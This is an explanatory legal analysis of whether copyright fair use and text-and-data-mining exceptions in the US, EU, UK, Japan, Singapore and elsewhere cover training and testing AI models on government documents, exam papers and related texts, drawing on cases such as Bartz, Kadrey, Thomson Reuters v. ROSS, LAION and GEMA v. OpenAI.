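The fair use argument is weaker for private material that a gazette merely mentions. Restrepo warned that UpCodes could not copy the whole of any standard just because a building code refers to it, since the answer depends on how much of the standard the law adopts. The trial court in the Public.Resource.Org case found infringement where a standard was not part of any law. A team that downloads every standard named in a gazette should therefore check each reference to see how much the law adopts, and not replace the version in the law with the publisher's latest one.

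A dataset designed only to test a model may also serve a different purpose from UpCodes and Public.Resource.Org, which help people find the rules that bind them. If the team cuts statutes into short passages and removes their titles and dates, the dataset may still work as a test but be useless to someone looking up the law. The team would then have to rely on the argument about testing that it uses for exam papers, although copyright protects these source texts less strongly.

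The law firm Reed Smith thinks some of the language in the UpCodes decision about copying whole texts for a new purpose is useful to AI developers. But the firm also describes access to legally binding standards as a narrow use and warns that the decision is "not a green light for AI training".

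## Does fair use in the United States cover training a model?

American courts have accepted fair use for training some AI models and rejected it for another. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California ruled that fair use covered training large language models on books. In September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled that it did not cover training a legal search engine on a publisher's notes. None of these cases involved government-owned text.

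Judges apply the same four factors to training a model as to publishing a benchmark, but the facts differ. A developer normally keeps its training copies on its own machines, so pupils and revision companies can't get free exam papers from them. However, the developer may sell the model, and the model may produce text that competes with the works in its training data.

### Two rulings about books

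In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It stored the files in a permanent library and trained models on selections from it.

Judge William Alsup assessed these uses separately. He found the training "exceedingly transformative" and fair, comparing the model to a person who reads books to learn to write something different. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given its users copies of their books. Alsup also found that scanning the purchased books was fair, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one and did not pass copies on. He found that keeping the pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic had meant to keep books in a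 general library even if it never trained on them, and Alsup thought a later fair use could not excuse taking books it could have bought.

The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing works. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing writers. He gave no weight to lost fees for training licences because, in his view, the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the claims over the pirated copies, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

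Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had discussed licences with publishers but then downloaded the books from pirate sites.

Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, because people read books for enjoyment or instruction, whereas Llama drafts emails, translates and writes code. Unlike Alsup, he did not treat the downloading as a separate use, because Meta had downloaded the books to train on them. He thought the piracy might still count against a developer if, for instance, its downloads had helped keep the pirate sites running, but the authors had no evidence of that.

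Chhabria considered three kinds of market harm. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but it could not produce more than about 50 words from any of them, even when an expert tried to extract them, so it was no substitute for reading one. He rejected the second, lost fees for training licences, as circular. He took the third, market dilution, much more seriously than Alsup had. A language model can generate an endless supply of romance or spy novels, which may reduce sales of human-written novels even if it copies no sentence from them. Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren ignored this difference in scale. He expected dilution to make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases, but the plaintiffs had barely argued the point and offered no evidence for it.

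Meta won largely because the thirteen authors who sued it did not present enough evidence. The decision binds only those authors, so another author with better evidence could bring the same claim and win.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers that answered questions with passages from about ten million uncopyrighted judicial opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explained that the system did not generate new text.

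ROSS needed examples to train its system to learn which passages answer which questions, so it hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which LegalEase labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. ROSS trained the system on the memos in machine-readable form.

LegalEase's writers based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. A headnote is a short statement of a legal point that an editor places above an opinion and links to the relevant passage. The "great" passages were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the memos drew on the editors' links as well as their wording.

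Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed in early 2021. An expert for ROSS identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, even though those questions differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and found undeniable copying of 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that these headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

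ROSS had an intuitive argument that its use of the headnotes served a different purpose from Westlaw's. Westlaw displays headnotes to lawyers, while ROSS used them only in training and never showed them to customers. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) writes that the court accepted this was "arguably" a slight difference but looked at what the training was for. Both companies used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

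The court distinguished ROSS's copying from the copying in two groups of earlier cases. Google had scanned whole libraries to build a search tool, which served a different purpose from reading the books and could lead people to buy them. In some software cases, companies had to copy a program to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. ROSS could have written its training questions from the opinions it already had. It used the headnotes because they saved time, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

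ROSS also said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which would be about 22,000, roughly ten times the number in the ruling. According to Brinsa, the small percentage did not help, because ROSS had taken more than it needed and each headnote was a complete work. On market harm, the court found that ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

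The appeals court was stricter than the trial court on the amount taken. In February 2025, the trial judge, Bibas, had counted that factor in ROSS's favour, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three cases.

| Ruling | Purpose of the use | Nature of the work | Amount taken | Effect on the market |
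|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz, training only | Developer | Authors | Developer | Developer |
| Kadrey | Developer | Authors | Developer | Developer |
| ROSS, trial court | Publisher | Developer | Developer | Publisher |
| ROSS, appeals court | Publisher | Developer, slightly | Publisher | Publisher |

A developer who trains on government reports would usually do better on the second factor than Anthropic or Meta did, because reports are more factual than novels. But ROSS lost its case even though it won that factor.

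Reactions to the appeal ruling depend partly on whose interests a group represents. Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule may come close to meeting that condition. On the rights holders' side, Madigan sees the decision as a warning to companies that build language models in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

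The court described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Its decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but the case involved a direct competitor whose system generated no text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect parties to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

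ROSS asked all the court's judges to rehear the appeal. It argued that the three-judge panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that ROSS plans to ask the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. The Supreme Court accepts very few such requests.

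### Free opinions and protected notes

ROSS could lawfully copy all ten million of its court opinions because they were government documents without copyright, and Thomson Reuters claimed no rights in them. ROSS lost because of a much smaller body of text that a private company had written about the opinions.

Many legal collections also mix judgments with a publisher's summaries and subject headings, which a filter that recognises judgments will not necessarily remove. A developer who cannot get the judgments from a court's own website should remove this editorial text before training. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would have its own copyright, because none of the 2,243 headnotes in the case was an exact copy.

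The ruling also affects how dataset builders write annotations. Suppose a team pays annotators to write a question about each of ten thousand free judgments. If the annotators read the judgments and write the questions themselves, the new text belongs to them or the team. If they paraphrase a publisher's headnotes, they are doing what LegalEase did, and the dataset would contain the publisher's expression.

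Outsourcing may not protect the team either. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for copying by LegalEase and its subcontractor, so the court did not have to decide whether it was. The team can reduce the risk by telling annotators which sources they may use and checking a sample of their questions against the obvious commercial sources.

The court's distinction between necessity and ease is harder to apply to a language model than to ROSS. ROSS needed questions about legal opinions and could have written them from the opinions. Training a language model takes a great deal of varied text, and the developer may not be able to replace one document with another. This argument for necessity is most convincing for a language with little digital text. In Sinhala, for example, government publications may make up much of the formal prose available. A developer working on English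 has large stocks of federal reports and other free documents, so a publisher could more easily argue that the developer copied protected ones for convenience.

### Two federal views that do not bind courts

The U.S. Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training in May 2025, a month before the rulings about books. The Office advises Congress and registers copyrights, but it does not decide infringement cases. Judges may adopt the report's reasoning if they find it persuasive.

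The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Its range runs from training for research, or for a closed system whose task does not substitute for the original works, to training a model to produce text substantially similar to the works in its training data. It thought commercial training on vast numbers of works to generate competing material went beyond established fair use, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally.

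Before Alsup and Chhabria ruled, the Office had mostly taken Chhabria's side on the points that would divide them. It treated market dilution as a real form of harm, while admitting that the theory was untested. It also thought that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case by itself. Unlike both judges, it would count lost licence fees as market harm if rights holders already offer training licences or are likely to.

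In September 2026, the US Justice Department took a position much more favourable to developers when it filed a statement supporting fair use in the litigation against OpenAI. The statement gives the executive branch's view of the law and is no more binding than the Office's report. ROSS pointed the Third Circuit to the statement, but Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against ROSS later that month.

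Two federal bodies therefore differ on how broad fair use is, and developers and rights holders can each cite the one that favors them. A dataset builder can't be sure that a court would agree with either body.

### The OpenAI litigation

The next major decision may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. He allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November and had not ruled as of 11 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

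The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works rather than reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that led to products competing with their own.

Two of the outside briefs take opposing positions. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that AI training has no transformative purpose, that a robust market for training licences already exists, and that OpenAI relies too heavily on the rulings about Anthropic and Meta. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that the training was highly transformative and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. Sag considers market dilution a poor fit for copyright because copyright gives rights to individual owners, while dilution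 is a speculative harm to writers collectively.

Sag accepts that lawful access to the works may matter in some circumstances, but he would consider it under the fourth factor, market effect, and not as a separate use. This suits developers who collect government documents, because text from a ministry's public website was not pirated, unlike the copies that cost Anthropic so much. A copy obtained by bypassing a login or a paywall would be harder to defend. To whatever extent good faith still matters to fair use, the Third Circuit counted similar conduct against ROSS, which had tried to get into Westlaw with someone else's credentials.

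Stein's decision will not settle the law nationwide, and the losing side will probably appeal. He must follow the federal appeals court in New York, which approved Google's book scanning but rejected fair use for a company's photocopies of journal articles and for the Internet Archive's free digital books.

### Government web pages in MixtureVitae

*MixtureVitae* (2025), by Nguyen, May and colleagues, applies the fair use argument to government documents. The paper introduces a public training corpus of about 211 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the text is in the public domain or under permissive licences, but the corpus also includes government web pages. In a legal appendix, the paper defends the use of these pages under each of the four fair use factors, which is much more than most dataset papers do.

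Section 105 makes a fair use defence unnecessary for text that US federal employees wrote as part of their jobs. The defence still matters for pages from states and foreign governments, and for anything on a federal site that someone else wrote.

The rulings about books favor training on such a corpus when a court considers the purpose of the use. A tax authority's page tells residents how to file a return, while a general-purpose model learns patterns of language that help it with thousands of unrelated tasks. The fair use argument is weaker if a company trains a model specifically to answer tax questions, because its customers would want the same information that the page provides, and a court that followed ROSS would look at the final product. But a tax authority that wants people to file correctly has less reason to object than Thomson Reuters did.

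Most government web pages are factual and already public, so the nature of the work favours the builders. They have copied many pages whole, but Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that a developer could reasonably copy entire books to train a language model. The Third Circuit's test of necessity is the main difficulty. The rest of *MixtureVitae* shows how much permissively licensed text is available, and a rights holder could ask why the builders needed protected pages as well. They could answer that official pages contain subject matter and wording that other sources lack.

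### Do governments have a market to lose?

On the fourth factor, Nguyen and colleagues argue that governments have no market to lose. Their argument is persuasive for an ordinary page that a ministry wrote itself and gives away. If a chatbot explains how to renew a passport, fewer people may visit the ministry's website, but the ministry loses no sales. Market dilution also has little effect, because officials will keep publishing passport rules however much similar text a model generates.

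The argument does not hold for all government documents, because public bodies sell some of them. Congress lets the Commerce Department hold copyright in standard reference data, which are carefully checked scientific measurements, and the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology charges for some of these databases. Ordnance Survey, Britain's government-owned mapping agency, earns much of its income by licensing map data. A developer who trained a competing product on either body's protected material would be in a position closer to ROSS's than to Meta's.

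A document can also be free online and on sale elsewhere. India's National Council of Educational Research and Training, a government body, posts its school textbooks as PDFs and sells printed copies. A general-purpose model trained on the PDFs is unlikely to replace the printed books. But a revision app that gives pupils close paraphrases of each chapter might replace them, even though the PDFs are free.

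Training licences are another possible market, but Alsup and Chhabria would both disregard it. Under their reasoning, a government could not complain merely that a developer hadn't paid to train. The trial judge in ROSS did count harm to a potential market for AI training data, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Under that approach, a weather service that already licenses its archive to AI companies would have a strong claim against a developer that copied it without a licence, especially if the developer had first asked for a price.

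More often, the problem is that someone other than the government owns the text. The fourth factor concerns the market for the copied work, whoever publishes it. A consultancy may write a report on hospital staffing, keep the copyright and let a health department post it. The department loses nothing when a developer copies the report, but the consultancy may sell the same analysis to other clients. The department's practice of giving information away does not rule out harm to that business, which depends on what the developer's model does.

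Government websites also publish text by people outside the government. Companies, charities and private citizens comment on proposed rules, and they normally keep the copyright when an agency posts their submissions. Most submissions have no market, but some include book chapters or articles from paid journals. Technical standards clearly have a market, as Restrepo recognised in the UpCodes case. The appeals courts that allowed people to post such standards relied on the public's need to read binding rules, and training a general-purpose model does not obviously serve that need.

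| Material on a government website | Who might lose sales | Fair use argument for training a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Free guidance written by officials | Probably nobody | Strong |
| Free copy of a textbook on sale in print | The public body or its publisher | Reasonable, unless the model reproduces the book |
| Database that the public body licenses | The public body | Weaker, especially if it offers training licences |
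| Report owned by a contractor | The contractor | Depends on the contractor's market |
| Private technical standard | The standards organisation | Uncertain, even if the standard is part of a law |

A web address shows who published a page but not who owns the words on it, so a corpus builder cannot use it to tell these categories apart. Copyright lines, author names and price lists give some indication of ownership. A builder cannot check billions of words by hand, but it can remove whole groups of pages that are likely to raise copyright problems, such as public submissions and shops. It can also search for common copyright notices before the cleaning software deletes them. This filtering would make the market argument more accurate, because the argument works for most of the pages that would remain.

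### Training on a corpus and publishing it

Nguyen and colleagues publish their corpus so that others can train on it, which goes beyond what the courts approved in the cases about books, where Anthropic and Meta were defending their own training. Chhabria left one claim against Meta undecided because it concerned distribution, which a ruling that training is fair does not settle. The plaintiffs said that Meta had uploaded parts of their books to strangers, since the file-sharing software it used can send pieces of a file to other users while downloading it.

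The publisher of a corpus can argue that sharing a dataset serves the same transformative purpose as training, and that few people would search through 211 billion tokens to read a ministry's web page. The argument is reasonable for pages that remain free at their source. It is weaker for a contractor's paid report that the crawl collected by accident, because anyone who finds the report in the corpus can read it without buying a copy, even if they never train a model.

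## Do other countries' exceptions cover training a model?

Japan and Singapore let companies train commercial models on protected documents without the owners' permission, subject to a few conditions. The European Union probably does too, unless the owner has opted out, but its top court has not yet ruled on this. British law permits computational analysis only for non-commercial research. India, Australia and Canada have no exception specifically for text and data mining.

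Unlike US fair use, a text-and-data-mining exception gives the developer a list of conditions to check, because the legislature has already approved the purpose. But most of these exceptions predate ChatGPT, which leaves room to argue that their wording does not fit a model that generates text. The UK enacted its exception in 2014, Japan in 2018, the EU in 2019 and Singapore in 2021.

### Japan and Singapore

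Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows anyone to use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if they do not intend to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work" or to let others enjoy them. Enjoyment here includes learning, so a pupil who studies a textbook enjoys it, but a company that copies the textbook to adjust a model's parameters does not. The article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use and doesn't require a research purpose.

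The use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The UK government summarises guidance in which Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs places three activities outside the article:

- Generating material similar to protected works, including by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents while it answers a question.
- Using material that the owner supplies expressly for information analysis, such as a commercial dataset.
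- Using material that the owner restricts by technical means, including robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that automated crawlers should avoid.

An exam board that sells a machine-readable question bank to AI companies could therefore object to unlicensed training on it, but a board that only posts PDFs for candidates has no such product to protect. The guidance does not bind Japanese courts.

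Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis". The Act defines this to include using works as examples to improve how a computer program handles that type of material, which describes training almost exactly. The exception applies equally to commercial and non-commercial users, and contracts cannot override it.

The user must have lawful access, so a developer cannot bypass a paywall. The UK government notes that the exception can cover an infringing copy if the user did not know it was infringing. This would help a laboratory that downloads a benchmark from a public site without knowing that the builder had no right to upload it. The laboratory may not use its copies for anything else, and it may share them only so that others can verify its results or join its research.

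### The two European exceptions

Both EU exceptions are in the 2019 copyright directive and share its definition of mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations (quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access, and the copyright owner cannot opt out. They may keep their copies securely for further research, including to verify results.

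Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose. They may keep copies only as long as mining requires. The copyright owner can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine, in machine-readable form if the work is online.

The choice between articles 3 and 4 matters for the two Greek exam benchmarks. Kyriazi and colleagues work at the Athena Research Center, which probably qualifies as a research organisation, so they can rely on article 3 for their own copying even if the education ministry opts out. A software company that copied the same exams would need article 4 and would have to respect the opt-out.

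It is disputed whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. A study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee concluded that it does not, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The study found that lawmakers intended the exceptions to cover extracting patterns for analysis, whereas a generative model recombines what it has learned into new content.

Two good arguments support applying article 4 to training. Under the definition of text and data mining, the information generated "includes but is not limited to" patterns, and a model's parameters are a record of patterns in text. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting article 4 opt-outs. Lawmakers would have had little reason to write that rule if they thought article 4 did not apply to training.

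Testing a model fits the definition less clearly than training does, because a test on exam questions generates information about the model rather than the exam. But the definition doesn't specify what the information must be about, so a university can reasonably argue that article 3 covers its tests.

### LAION and the building of a dataset

In the leading European case on dataset building, Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit research association in Hamburg, for copying one of his photographs. LAION built a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, it downloaded the photograph from a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloading. LAION's software checked whether the picture matched its description. The finished dataset contains links and descriptions rather than the images themselves, as the law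 firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) explains, so Kneschke sued over the copy LAION had made while building it.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed photographer Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024. The city's court of appeal upheld that decision in December 2025, applying Germany's version of article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. According to the appeal court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht*, building the dataset was itself applied research because it was methodical, open to checking and aimed at gaining knowledge later. The court said it didn't matter that commercial companies could also use the dataset, because no company had a decisive influence over LAION.

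Under that reasoning, a university that builds a corpus of ministry reports and lets everyone use it does not have to prove that every later user is a researcher. In contrast, the British court in *Sillitoe* refused to let a publisher rely on its readers' private study.

The appeal judges also found that LAION could rely on article 4, although the agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. The Regional Court had suggested that plain language might count as machine-readable if software could detect it. According to Mondaq's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training*, the appeal judges required that a machine be able to interpret the reservation, not just detect it, and Kneschke had not shown that one could do so in 2021.

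Chambers reports that both courts expressly avoided deciding whether training a model on the dataset would be lawful. The law firm Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* notes the appeal judges' side remark that later training would also be scientific research. That remark is little help to a company training a commercial product, because article 3 protects only certain kinds of institution.

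Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice with the appeal judges' permission. CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, reports in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* that the appeal court also applied the three-step test and found no undue harm to his interests. The Federal Court can revisit all of this, so the Hamburg ruling is not final.

### GEMA v. OpenAI and memorised text

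GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA on 11 November 2025.

The court accepted that article 4 generally covers mining for AI training, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*. But it found that the models' parameters still contained the lyrics in a form that users could recover. It treated this as a separate reproduction outside the exception, because a developer can extract patterns from a text without storing the text. The court also found that ChatGPT's output infringed copyright.

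The ruling makes memorisation a legal problem for the developer even if collecting and analysing the text was lawful. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* criticises the court for treating a fragment of about fifteen words as infringement and argues for a minimum threshold. Many exam questions are about as long as that fragment, so under the Munich approach a developer who trains on past papers should remove duplicates and check whether the model can reproduce the questions.

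A week earlier, the English High Court had reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), holding that an image model was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs in its training data because it did not store them. Getty obtained permission to appeal. The two cases involved different models, statutes and evidence of memorisation, but a developer who distributes the same model in both countries could face a claim in Germany that would fail in England.

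### Like Company v. Google

Like Company, a Hungarian website operator, brought the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. It had published an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that when someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, it added details that were not there, including the dimensions of a pool. Like Company sued in Budapest under a special EU right for press publishers rather than under copyright.

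The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training a language model reproduces press articles and, if so, whether article 4 permits it. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the training questions. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also thought that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the press right covers.

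He answered the questions anyway, for completeness. In his view, training involves reproduction, but article 4 generally permits it, and the three-step test does not require a narrower reading. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the two conditions he attached. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs.

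This is the strongest support so far for training under EU law, but Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. The judges often follow an Advocate General's advice, and if they do so here, they will not rule on training. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged them to be cautious with the case. The judges have begun deliberating.

Most of Szpunar's opinion is about chatbots that retrieve articles while answering a question. He thinks such an answer may infringe the press right if the chatbot got past a paywall, or if the answer reuses so much of the article's wording that readers don't need the original. Merely repeating the facts does not infringe it. Training and answering can also be treated separately for a government-information chatbot. Article 4 may cover training it on ministry guidance, but each answer that copies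 a page's wording needs its own legal basis.

### How a ministry opts out

According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to reserve rights, along with Google's control for keeping a site out of its AI training. Szpunar also thinks a sentence in a website's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. Recital 18 of the directive supports this view, since it lists terms and conditions among machine-readable means.

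This can be reconciled with the Hamburg ruling, because the appeal judges asked what machines could interpret in 2021. Language models now read ordinary prose well. A plain-language reservation that failed against LAION might therefore succeed against a developer who crawls the same page today, so whether an opt-out was valid can depend on when the dataset was collected.

Many public bodies, including ministries, use robots.txt files to block crawlers because they want to reduce the load on their servers or keep draft pages out of search results. It is debatable whether such a general block "expressly" reserves the right to mine. A developer can avoid the question by leaving the blocked pages out of the dataset.

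Opt-outs also tend to get lost when people republish documents. A robots.txt file applies to only one website. Once a dataset builder has uploaded a ministry's exam papers to Hugging Face, a crawler that visits Hugging Face reads that site's robots.txt, not the ministry's. The ministry can argue that it has reserved its rights in the work wherever a copy appears, but the next developer may have no practical way to know about the reservation. A builder can reduce the problem by recording each document's source address and any reservation it found there.

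These rules may change. In response to a European Commission call for evidence on copyright, the consumer organisation Euroconsumers (2026) urged the Commission not to narrow the exceptions for generative AI. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise but says it works only if reservations are standard and machine-readable. Developers and rights holders both have reason to want such a standard.

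### The United Kingdom

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 permits anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The user must acknowledge the source where practicable. A university can therefore copy ministry reports and train an experimental model on them. The exception does not let a company do the same for a product it intends to sell.

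This limit affects British firms that take a model from abroad and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The UK government says many firms in the country do this, and gives the example of a legal research tool fine-tuned on legislation and case law. British statutes are under Crown copyright, so a firm building such a tool needs a licence or some other exception.

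In its December 2024 consultation, the government preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, much like article 4. It received 11,520 responses, most of them opposed to the idea. Creative businesses feared competition from models trained on their own work, while some AI developers thought an opt-out would be stricter than the rules abroad. In its March 2026 report, the government dropped its preference and promised to gather more evidence. It said it would not change copyright law until confident that a reform would meet its aims, and proposed in the meantime to develop best practice on disclosing training sources.

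| Provision | Who may rely on it | Purpose | Can the owner opt out? | Can the user share the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan article 30-4 | Anyone | Any use without enjoyment of the work's content | Not in the statute, but the guidance respects robots.txt | Possibly, if sharing serves the same purpose |
| Singapore section 244 | Anyone | Computational data analysis | No | Only for verification or joint research |
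| EU article 3 | Research and heritage institutions | Scientific research | No | Not under the directive; Germany allows limited sharing |
| EU article 4 | Anyone | Any mining | Yes | No |
| UK section 29A | Anyone | Non-commercial research | No | Only with the owner's permission |

### Countries without a mining exception

India may introduce a compulsory licence that would let developers train AI on any copyright material they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a central body, which would pass the money to the organisations that collect royalties for owners. The government department responsible for copyright proposed the licence in a working paper in December 2025. The consultation ended on 6 February 2026, and the UK government reported in March that India had not yet responded.

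The proposal would give companies a clear basis for training on Indian state textbooks and exam papers. The state owns many of these, so public bodies might be among those entitled to payment. Developers would need the licence less for judgments and commission reports, since Indian law already lets anyone reproduce most of them. Permission to train might not include permission to publish the training data.

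Australia's government announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception, although it would keep talking to the creative and AI industries. Canada consulted between October 2023 and January 2024 and was still considering its options in March 2026. In both countries, developers have to fit training into fair dealing or get a licence. Canada's Supreme Court reads "research" broadly enough to include commercial work, so fair dealing is easier to argue there, but a court would still have to find the copying fair.

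The copyright statutes of Sri Lanka and Indonesia do not mention text and data mining. In Sri Lanka, a developer would rely on fair use under section 11. A judge there might find the American rulings on training persuasive, but those rulings conflict.

Indonesia's article 44 suits research better than commercial products. A university training a small Indonesian model on government reports could plausibly rely on it, but would have to cite its sources in full, which is hard with millions of documents. A company building a commercial chatbot would first have to persuade a court that product development is research. The copyright bill before the Indonesian legislature could change the position of both.

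### Does a mining exception let anyone publish the corpus?

The EU's two articles permit copying but not publication. British law is stricter, because section 29A makes it an infringement to transfer the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission.

Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the appeal judges counted both creating and publishing LAION's dataset as research. But LAION published links, so anyone who wanted Kneschke's photograph had to fetch it from the agency's website, where the agency still controlled access. The ruling may not extend to a benchmark that prints the full text of each exam question, because that gives readers the work itself.

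*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) followed LAION's example with text. The project processed 122 million documents, about 314 billion tokens, from the websites of German academic institutions, but released only an index. The index lists each document's web address, crawl history and labels for qualities such as educational value. A separate program lets users download the pages from their original sites and extract the text.

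Their reason was that they considered the European rules on redistributing a corpus far less settled than the rules on mining one. They cited a 2026 report in which Maria Drabczyk and Alek Tarkowski found that other research consortia have the same problem and have built corpora they do not dare to release. Drabczyk and Tarkowski propose a statutory right to share research datasets so that others can verify the work.

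A dataset published as links becomes harder to reconstruct as documents change or disappear. On 3 August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to retrieve a sample of 20,000 documents from the index. They could still download 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs. Age explained much of the loss. The rates were 19% and 18% for documents from the February 2013 crawl, and 75% and 83% for those from the June 2025 crawl. Users would recover exactly the same text for only 5% of web pages and 8% of PDFs, because pages change and text-recognition software does not always give the same result twice.

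Missing pages are less of a problem for a training corpus than for a benchmark. A developer who loses a quarter of the pages still has billions of words and can replace the missing pages with others. If a benchmark loses pages, two laboratories that download the questions a year apart will give their models different tests. Links are therefore a poor substitute for publishing exam questions unless the ministry keeps its old papers at stable addresses.

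Idahl and colleagues also say they may give named researchers temporary access to the full text for non-commercial replication, if the law allows it. This is close to the limited sharing that German law permits. A benchmark builder in Germany could do the same with exam questions. The dataset would be less convenient to use, but the answers would be less likely to end up in models' training data.

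Of the exceptions in the table, Japan's allows a publisher to do the most, since it permits use "in any way". A builder who uploads a corpus in a form that only software can sensibly use could argue that nobody will read it for its content. This argument is plausible for scrambled or tokenised text, but harder to make for exam questions in a searchable table, which a pupil can read as easily as the original paper.

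### A team in Sri Lanka and Japan

SinhalaMMLU has authors in Japan and Sri Lanka. Suppose team members in Colombo copy the questions from the ministry's PDFs, colleagues in Japan test models on them, and the team then uploads the dataset to an American host.

The copies in Colombo fall under Sri Lankan law, so the team must show that its copying is fair under section 11. It has a good argument while the file stays private. When the Japanese members download the file, they make new copies in Japan, and article 30-4 applies to those. The testing is probably lawful there because a program feeds the questions to a model without anyone reading them for their content, and the ministry doesn't sell the questions for data analysis. The Japanese members therefore have a stronger legal position than their colleagues, although both groups hold the same file for the same project.

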